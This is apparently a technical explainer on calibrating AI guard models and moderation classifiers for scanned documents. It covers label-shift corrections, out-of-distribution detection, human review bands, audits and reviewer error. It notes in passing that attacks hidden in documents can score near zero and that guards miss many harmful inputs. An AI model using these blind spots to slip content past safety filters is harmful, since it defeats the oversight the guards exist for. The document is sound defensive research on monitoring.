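If harm is simply rarer in documents than in chat, the company can rescale the odds, as in the earlier example of invoices and claim forms. This follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the rate of harm in chat, the odds that an item with score s is harmful are:

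odds = π / (1 − π) × P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more often harmful items get this score than harmless ones. If it is the same in documents and only the rate changes, to π′, the likelihood ratio cancels out:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose 5% of chat messages are harmful and 0.5% of document passages are. A calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 on chat. On documents, the same score means odds of 4 × 0.00503 / 0.0526, or about 0.38, which is a probability of about 0.28. A document passage has an 80% chance of being harmful only if its original score is about 0.98. This correction is a special case of Platt scaling, with a = 1 and b = −2.35.

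This correction can work well when its assumption holds. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), correcting with estimated rates gave almost the same result as correcting with the true rates, and both were close to perfect calibration.

The assumption is that harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. In the example, the likelihood ratio for a score of 0.8 is 76. With scans, OCR errors might halve the share of harmful items that get this score, and harmless crime reports might double the share of harmless items that do. If both happened, the ratio would be 19, and the true probability of harm would be about 9% rather than 28%.

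More fundamentally, Wu and Resnick point out that the correction suits cases in which the label produces the content, as a disease produces symptoms. In many social media settings, the content comes first and readers then judge it, so it may be more plausible to assume that the calibration curve stays the same. A score of 0.8 would then still mean an 80% chance of harm in documents, but fewer documents would get that score. The two assumptions lead to opposite advice, and the second can also fail, because different kinds of content with the same score can have different rates of harm.

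Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when the wrong assumption is chosen. In one case, the true rate of the target class rose from 20% to 60%. Under the wrong assumption, a strong classifier gave a tolerable estimate of 53%, but a weak one gave 24%. In another case, a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98% when the true rate was 33%. They suggest using two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the two estimates agree. Labelling a sample from the new channel is a more direct check.

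### Estimating the new rate without labels

The company may not know the rate of harm in documents. An old method, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) traces to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, estimates it from unlabelled scores:

1. Start with the rate of harm in chat.
2. Correct every document's score for the current estimate of the rate.
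3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose 76% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones score 0.8, and all the others score 0.013. These scores are calibrated for chat, where 5% of items are harmful. In documents, only 0.5% are harmful. Without any new labels, the method's estimate of the harmful share starts at 5%, then falls to 2.3%, 1.5%, 1.1% and eventually the correct 0.5%.

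If the scanner's noise makes 2% of harmless items score 0.8, the method estimates the rate at 1.8%, more than three times its true value, and the error can't be detected from the scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also notes that the method requires a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier. Few guard models meet both conditions. Temperature scaling may not calibrate a model well enough, because the 2019 paper found that it can leave the average score systematically above or below the true rate.

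*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method, which estimates the calibration error itself by reweighting the old labelled items to match the new rates. In the example, 3.8% of all chat items are both harmful and scored 0.8. Harm is a tenth as common in documents, so 0.38% of all documents should be both. If 1.375% of documents score 0.8, about 28% of those should be harmful, which is 52 points below the 80% expected from a calibrated score. The estimates were reliable in tests on images, but they depend on the same assumption about harmful and harmless items. The group later used a similar estimate to recalibrate scores in *LaSCal*.

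Rates of harm can also change from week to week. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*. They use a separate calibrated classifier solely to estimate the current rates from unlabelled data.

When the mix of content changes, a company could instead fit the curve with more weight on the chat messages that most resemble documents. This works in theory if the same content always has the same chance of being harmful and if chat contains enough document-like messages. Afrin and Shihab's version worked on artificial data that met these conditions, but it made no difference on real tasks because the texts from different tasks barely overlapped. A company whose customers never type contracts into the chat has no suitable messages to weight.

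Afrin and Shihab show by example that no method can avoid assumptions altogether. If every scan in a batch gets the same score, the unlabelled data look identical whether 25% or 75% of the scans are harmful. The method would therefore return the same corrected score in both cases, and that score would be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

### Blank inputs and average scores

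Liu and colleagues tested two other ways to correct guard models without labels. In contextual calibration, the company first submits a blank input and records the shares that the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe". It then divides the shares for each real input by those for the blank one and rescales them to sum to one. In terms of odds:

new odds of "unsafe" = old odds × blank "safe" share / blank "unsafe" share

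The method adjusts scores so that a blank input favours neither answer. Given a blank prompt, Llama Guard 3 assigns "safe" a probability of 90.5%, so the method multiplies the model's odds of harm by about 9.5, which raises a score of 0.3 to 0.80. Unlike temperature scaling, this adjustment can change verdicts.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. For WildGuard, it raised the average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of harm by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67.

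On chatbot answers, the method increased the average error for seven of the nine guards. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor guide to a guard's bias on text of several sentences, so the method may also work poorly on documents. A company could submit a blank scanned page to measure the bias on scans, but it would have to test whether the correction helped.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the guard's average score over a batch of unlabelled items. This is risky when harm is rare. If documents score 0.02 on average, the method turns a score of 0.02 into 0.5, so every document scoring above average looks more likely harmful than not. Liu and colleagues found the reverse problem on a set of only harmful prompts, where batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

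### What a few new labels can do

Afrin and Shihab also tested how well a correction fitted on one task, such as maths, summarisation or programming, works on another. Eight small language models judged answers in eight tasks, giving 448 combinations of model, fitting task and test task. The last column shows how often the correction increased the average squared error.

| Correction | Average ECE | Made worse |
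|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | |
| Temperature, from one other task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all other tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt, from one other task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from one other task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt, then correction for estimated rates | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new task | 0.257 | 12% |

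The correction for changed rates did worst, although it had worked on artificial data in which only the rates changed. The real tasks evidently differed in other ways too, as chat and scans do. Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than any correction from elsewhere. Each test used only 24 items, so individual results are noisy and the averages matter more.

An ECE of 0.254 is still very poor. These judges were small and badly calibrated to begin with, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a better judge, also did best with new labels. Platt scaling from other tasks made its scores worse on average, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels never made them worse.

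Results for guard models are similar. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for three versions of Llama Guard on 100 prompts from the same source as the test prompts. This lowered the ECE of the first version from 28.6% to 19.9%, while a temperature fitted on a different dataset lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3, the ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4% with the matching prompts and barely changed with those from the different dataset. Labelling 100 items per channel therefore seems well worth the effort, but it won't necessarily produce scores that a company can read as probabilities.

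A classifier can be equally accurate on chat and documents while its scores mean very different things in each, so comparing accuracy is a poor way to decide whether to recalibrate. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the gap in accuracy between tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with how badly Platt scaling transferred, and 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Their formal test to prove that a correction had failed detected only 13% of the failures, even with 1,024 labels, so a company with few labels would do better to use them to fit a correction than to test one.

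### When the correction stops working

*Available Guardrails* tested what happens after conditions change, using a system that makes a decision automatically only if its confidence is high enough. The system uses labelled examples to certify that at least a target share of those decisions, 90% by default, is right. The experiments on changing conditions sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. They don't involve moderation, but the statistical problem is similar.

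First, the researchers changed only how common each kind of request was, raising the share that fitted none of the known intents from about 6% in the original data to 30%. With the old thresholds, only 75.3% of automatic decisions were right. Reweighting the labelled examples with the exact new rates raised this to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of requests automatically. With estimated rates, it decided 68.7% of requests automatically, and 86.7% of those decisions were right, just short of the target.

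The next experiment simulated concept shift, which reweighting can't correct. It left the requests unchanged but turned some confident correct answers into errors. When 5% of these answers became wrong, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the system decided 51.7% of requests automatically. At 10%, the system couldn't certify any automatic decisions, even with new labels.

The system was also slow to detect such changes. The researchers labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for problems at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases. If each check is one labelled request, 2,000 checks correspond to 40,000 requests, most of which the system would have handled before anyone knew of a problem.

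Certification can require many labels. If the true error rate is 5%, a company needs 179 automatically decided examples for an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below 10%. To certify five groups at once, such as four channels and one special document type, it needs 287 examples in each. The gap between the true error rate and the 10% limit matters far more than the number of groups. With 50 groups, the company needs 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

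Missed harm is even harder to monitor when it is rare. Suppose the share of harmful pages among those that pass the filter doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. A reviewer who reads 2,000 random pages that passed would expect to find one harmful page before the change and two after. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so it wouldn't justify an alarm.

Changes in the software are much easier to catch. The company can keep its matched set and score it again whenever the vendor updates the classifier or anyone changes the scanner settings or OCR software. The human ratings stay valid, so the company doesn't need new labels. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores in May 2022, and routine rescoring would have revealed this the same day. Rescoring wouldn't reveal a change in what customers upload, so the company still has to label some new pages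 from each channel.

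## Can unfamiliar or uncertain inputs be recognised and sent to human review?

Only some unfamiliar or uncertain inputs can be recognised and sent to human review. A classifier's score can show uncertainty, and other measures can show that an input is unlike the training data, but both often miss harmful pages that score near zero. Random audits and simple rules, such as reviewing every scan at first, help catch the rest.

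Deferral means sending an item to a person instead of letting the classifier decide. One reason to defer is that the classifier is unsure. "I'll kill you for this" in a letter between friends could be a joke or a threat, and a classifier that has seen thousands of similar sentences may reasonably score it 0.5. Another reason is that the input is unlike the training data, such as a photographed page of a handwritten diary. The classifier may still give such a page a confident score.

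The studies of these methods mostly tested them on text or on classifying documents by type. The idea that they would also work for harm scores on scans and photos, or for severity levels, is an inference.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of items that the system still decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. If the system decides k of N items and gets e of those k wrong:

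coverage = k / N

selective risk = e / k

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pages. The company sends the 200 least confident verdicts to reviewers, and 60 of those are wrong. The classifier decides the other 800 pages alone (80% coverage) and gets 40 wrong, a selective risk of 5%, which is half the original error rate. In Hu's tests on chat, reviewing the less confident half had a similar effect for most models.

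Selective risk, like expected calibration error (ECE), can hide rare misses. If one page in 200 is harmful, a system that passes every page has full coverage and a selective risk of only 0.5%. The company therefore also needs to track the miss rate.

### Reviewing the most uncertain items

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied which comments to send when moderators have time for only a fixed share. If p is the probability that a comment is toxic, the uncertainty is:

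u = p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and to 0.005 when p is 0.005.

The researchers trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. Sending the most uncertain comments gave better overall results than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores. On the Wikipedia comments, this choice mattered more than which of five methods the researchers used to estimate uncertainty. If moderators are always right, the gain is easy to calculate:

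accuracy with review = accuracy alone + share reviewed × share of reviewed items the classifier got wrong

If moderators read 10% of comments and the classifier was wrong on 30% of those, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points.

The move to news comments resembles the company's move to documents but is milder. The standard classifier's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.780, but a company that tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement, from 92.3% to 96.3%. Accuracy rose because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites. Only about 2.5% of comments there were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 97.5% accurate.

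Uncertainty also predicted the classifier's mistakes slightly less well, scoring 0.358 instead of 0.405. This score tends to fall when mistakes are rarer, as they were here, so uncertainty may not have become much less informative.

A probability near 0.5 shows that a classifier is unsure whether content is harmful, but no severity level does. A level of 2 means mild harm, so a company that sends levels 2 and 3 to reviewers is selecting mildly harmful content. It needs a separate measure of confidence to find uncertain verdicts.

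### Two scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Two common methods use the raw values, z, that a classifier computes for each of its K categories before turning them into probabilities. The first takes the highest probability:

highest softmax probability = max_i [ e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j) ]

The second is the energy score, where T is a constant that researchers usually set to 1:

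energy score = T × log Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

With either method, the system defers when the score is below a chosen threshold.

The highest probability and the energy score can give different results. Suppose a classifier with three categories computes the raw values 8, 2 and 1 for one page and 3, −3 and −4 for another. The highest probability is 0.997 for both pages because the differences between the values are the same, but the energy scores are about 8 and 3. If unfamiliar pages tend to produce lower raw values, the energy score can reflect this even though the probability can't.

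If a guard model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" and its harm score is p, its highest probability is the larger of p and 1 − p. Sending inputs to review when this probability is 0.8 or less is the same as reviewing harm scores from 0.2 to 0.8, so this method adds nothing to an ordinary review band. The energy score could add information, but a company can't calculate it from a service that returns only the final harm score.

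### Old scans and newer documents

The best-known test of these methods on documents uses RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The pages date from 2006 or earlier and belong to 16 types, such as letters, invoices and resumes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) added two test sets. RVL-CDIP-N has 1,002 documents of the same types from new sources, and most of these documents were never on paper. RVL-CDIP-O has 3,415 documents of types outside the original 16, such as court filings, sheet music and timetables.

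The table shows results for four classifiers trained on the old scans. Confidence is the highest softmax probability, and the AUC columns give the chance that a document of a familiar type gets a higher confidence than one of an unfamiliar type.

| Classifier | Accuracy, old scans | Accuracy, newer documents | AUC, old scans vs unfamiliar types | AUC, newer documents vs unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
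| DiT | 0.933 | 0.786 | 0.894 | 0.728 |
| VGG-16 | 0.905 | 0.668 | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.842 | 0.620 |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 33 percentage points on newer documents of the same types. LayoutLMv2's accuracy fell the most, perhaps partly because of weak OCR. Larson and colleagues used the free program Tesseract, while LayoutLMv2's developers had used a commercial OCR system from Microsoft when they reported an accuracy of 0.953 on the old scans.

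The confidence scores separated unfamiliar document types fairly well from the old scans but poorly from the newer documents. Even for DiT, the best of the classifiers, the scores for the newer documents and the unfamiliar types overlapped heavily. A threshold that sent most of the sheet music to human review would also have sent many ordinary invoices. The energy score was no better overall, with AUCs between 0.554 and 0.753 for separating unfamiliar types from the newer documents.

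These results show that a classifier can be confidently wrong about a page simply because the page looks different from its training data. They don't measure how many harmful pages a guard model would miss, because the classifiers were sorting documents by type, such as invoice or letter, rather than judging harm.

### What later work achieved

Newer models have mostly solved the accuracy problem. Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained Meta's multimodal model Llama 3.2 on just 1,600 of the old scans. The model classified 94.2% or 96.2% of the newer documents correctly, depending on the training method. They caution that some of these documents are public and may have been in Llama's original training data.

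The old labels were also part of the problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed the whole collection and found about 10.5% of its labels were wrong. Retraining one model, LayoutLMv3, on corrected labels raised its accuracy on the newer documents from 83.7% to 97.2%, mostly because it learned to recognise handwritten pages. Models that used only the page image also improved, but reached just 73% to 87%.

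Recognising unfamiliar types has proved harder. On the harder comparison, with a slightly smaller set of unfamiliar documents, the best model trained on corrected labels had an AUC of 0.947. SigLIP 2, a general model for images and text that was not trained on the tobacco scans, reached 0.916. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a company has to choose one. Larson and Leach set the threshold so that the system would accept 95% of the newer documents of familiar types. With the two scores defined above, the best of 13 models trained on the original labels still accepted 59.5% of the unfamiliar documents. SigLIP 2 accepted 24.5% with a third score, GEN, which measures how spread out the category probabilities are.

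Suppose a company receives 100,000 pages a day, of which 2,000 are of unfamiliar types, and its detector matches this best result. The detector sends 1,510 of the unfamiliar pages to reviewers and lets 490 through. It also sends 4,900 familiar pages, so less than a quarter of the review queue is unfamiliar, and most of those unfamiliar pages are probably harmless.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. For another model, LayoutLM, four confidence scores had AUCs within 0.011 of each other when separating the old scans from the unfamiliar documents. But at the threshold that kept 95% of the old scans, the model accepted 58% to 83% of the unfamiliar documents, depending on the score. A company should test the score and threshold it plans to use.

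When Larson and Leach compared nine models before and after correcting the training labels, all nine became more confident on unfamiliar documents. Most still became better at separating familiar from unfamiliar documents, but only because their confidence on familiar types rose even more.

Larson and Leach think the models that see only the page image learned what the old scans look like. Such a model can easily distinguish a clean digital page from those scans, but the company doesn't need a detector for this because it can already tell from the file whether a customer has uploaded a scan.

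### Learning when a verdict is wrong

A company can train a second model to predict whether the classifier's verdict is right, instead of relying on one confidence score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for nine general-purpose language models that moderated text and short videos. Their second model is a simple linear model that uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two special answers that the language model can give instead of yes or no.

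One of these answers means that the evidence is inconclusive, and the other means that the policy is. This distinction would be useful for documents. An illegible stamp is a problem with the evidence, which a reviewer might solve by looking at the original. The policy may not cover a slur quoted in a court record, and a company that fixes that gap won't have to send every similar page to a reviewer.

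The system trusts a verdict if the predicted chance that it is right reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose to minimise this cost:

C = c_error × trusted errors + (c_review − c_error) × caught errors + c_review × unnecessary reviews

Here c_error is the cost of a wrong verdict and c_review is the cost of a review. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Zefr, set the review cost at about 0.64 times the error cost. They based the error cost on lost business, not on harm to the people affected.

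On OpenAI's moderation dataset, trusting every GPT-4o mini verdict would have cost a reported $127. The second model sent 148 items to review and reduced the cost to $38. The best simple confidence measure sent 331 items to review and cost $132, slightly more than using no review.

The $38 total is too low, because the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The test set contained 150 errors, so $127 works out at about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. The formula counts each caught error as a saving twice, first by leaving it out of the trusted errors and then by subtracting its cost again. The reported F1 scores imply a total of about $120 with the second model, compared with just over $200 with the simple measure. The second model is still clearly cheaper than the simple measure, but it saves little compared with having no review.

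That isn't surprising at these prices. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost only when:

chance that the verdict is wrong > c_review / c_error

If a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake, it is worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and the company could then simply reverse the verdict. But for a serious harm, such as a missed threat that costs $50, a $0.50 review is worthwhile whenever the verdict has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. To apply this rule, the company needs probabilities that are calibrated near 1%. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity, but their formula uses fixed costs.

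The gains were less consistent on the videos. For GPT-4o mini, the reported cost fell from $37 to $22, but for two of the open models it didn't fall. For one Gemini model, the second model was worse than the simple measures at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. Each video test had only 45 errors, so some of this variation may be due to chance. A separate second model was trained on each dataset, so none trained on text was tested on videos.

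*CorrectGuard* is closer to a test of that kind, although all its data were text. It used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary text, and tested each second model on a dataset left out of that model's training. The three guard models were wrong on 31% to 42% of inputs and missed 46% to 59% of the harmful ones, so there were many mistakes to find.

The second models' probabilities were unreliable, with an average ECE of 0.206 at best, but their rankings were more useful. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the best second model for each guard cut selective risk from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The system could keep 24% to 36% of the guards' verdicts with selective risk limited to 10%, and 38% to 52% with a limit of 15%. These figures come from curves drawn with the correct labels, so a company with no labelled documents wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

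A general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, did even better at spotting wrong verdicts when given ten labelled examples. In its best set-up for each guard, it correctly judged 79% to 84% of the verdicts. But predicting that a yes/no verdict is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, so a company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every item could use it as the classifier instead.

*CorrectGuard* is meant to check guards in services where people aren't allowed to read what customers submit. A company that handles medical letters, for example, may have promised customers that no one will read them. Such a company can't send doubtful verdicts to human reviewers, so the paper suggests sending them to a stronger automated model where the privacy rules permit it.

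### What a review band costs and what it misses

If a company sends 5% of 100,000 pages a day to reviewers and each page takes one minute, the reviews take about 83 hours a day. That requires 14 people reading for six hours each. Dense pages would take longer. To keep selective risk below 10% with a system that performed like the ones in *CorrectGuard*, the company would have to review 64% to 76% of the pages, which would take more than 1,000 hours a day.

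That work may still not correct the most worrying mistakes. In this invented example, the company blocks pages that score above 0.8 and reviews those from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Harm score | Pages | Harmful pages | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 400 | Block |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5,000 | 50 | Review |
| Below 0.2 | 94,400 | 50 | Pass |

Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, the company misses 50 of the 500 harmful pages, or 10%. Hiring more reviewers for the same band doesn't change that. Extending the band down to 0.05 would add many pages to the queue but wouldn't help if the missed pages score below 0.01, like many of the attacks that Biswas hid in documents. Sorting the queue by p(1 − p) would put those pages last.

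An out-of-distribution score might catch some of these pages, but not an insult that a multimodal model has misread as a polite word, because the extracted text looks ordinary.

### Random audits and rules by channel

In a random audit, reviewers read a sample of the pages that passed, whatever their scores. Suppose they read 500 of the 94,400 passed pages each day, which takes a little over eight hours. Only about one passed page in 1,900 is harmful, so they would find one roughly every four days. This makes the audit almost useless for catching harmful pages, but it is valuable for measuring how many the system misses, because it can find those that scored outside the review band. After 30 days, the reviewers would find about eight harmful pages, which suggests that the system misses somewhere between 20 and 100 a day.

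The company should sample each channel separately. If scans make up 5% of uploads, a random sample of 500 pages contains only about 25 scans, and a serious problem with them could go unnoticed for weeks. Reading 125 pages from each of the four channels takes the same time and includes five times as many scans. To estimate the overall miss rate, the company must then weight each channel's results by its share of uploads, just as it would weight results from a sample chosen by score.

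The company could go further and set a rule by channel, reviewing every scan, whatever its score, when it first starts accepting them. With 5,000 scans a day, that would add another 83 hours of work a day, but it wouldn't have to last long. If 0.5% of scans are harmful, reviewers would find about 25 a day, and in less than six days they would have the 138 needed to estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points. Because they read everything, the sample would include harmful pages that score near zero. The company could then choose a threshold for scans, or keep reviewing them all if no threshold works.

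Another useful rule is to send a page to human review when the OCR software finds no text on it. A text classifier will probably rate such a page safe, since Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both rated a blank prompt safe.

Blank OCR results aren't rare on old scans. Larson and Leach ran two OCR programs, Amazon's Textract and the free Tesseract, on all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. Each found no text on about 4% of pages, but these were mostly different pages. On about 21,000 pages, only one program found text. Many of these were file folder covers with little to read, and some of the text may have been spurious. On handwritten pages where both programs found text, they typically agreed on only 9% of the words. A company could run two programs and have people review the pages where the results differ a lot, but that would include most of its handwritten pages.

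### Reviewers make mistakes too

Kivlichan and colleagues assumed that moderators are always right, and noted that real ones may bring further difficulties. If reviewers make mistakes, the error rate of the whole system is:

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error rate

In the earlier example, coverage was 80% and selective risk was 5%. With perfect reviewers, the total error would be 4%. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of the pages they receive, the total rises to 6%. Review is still worthwhile, because the classifier was wrong on 30% of those pages. But people often disagree about the pages in the queue too, so a reviewer's error rate on easy pages is a poor guide to their error rate on these.

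Reviewers' false alarms are a particular problem for audits. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of harmless pages as harmful, then in the 30-day audit of 15,000 pages they would flag about 300 harmless pages along with the eight harmful ones. The company would then think its system was missing almost 40 times as many harmful pages as it really was. A second person could check the 308 flagged pages in about five hours. If the two people's mistakes were independent, this would leave about six false alarms, and a third check would remove nearly all of those. But a harmless page that misleads one reviewer, such as a crime report, may well mislead the next, so the extra checks could remove fewer false alarms than this.

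*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests using a language model to check human reviewers. The model and a person rate the same content, and if they disagree and the model is confident enough, the content goes to one or more additional people. This limits the extra work to disputed items, but it can't help when the person and the model make the same mistake.

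The company can at least avoid causing such shared mistakes by showing reviewers the original page. If they see only the text that the OCR software extracted, they will miss the same garbled threat that the classifier missed, and the audit will record the page as safe.
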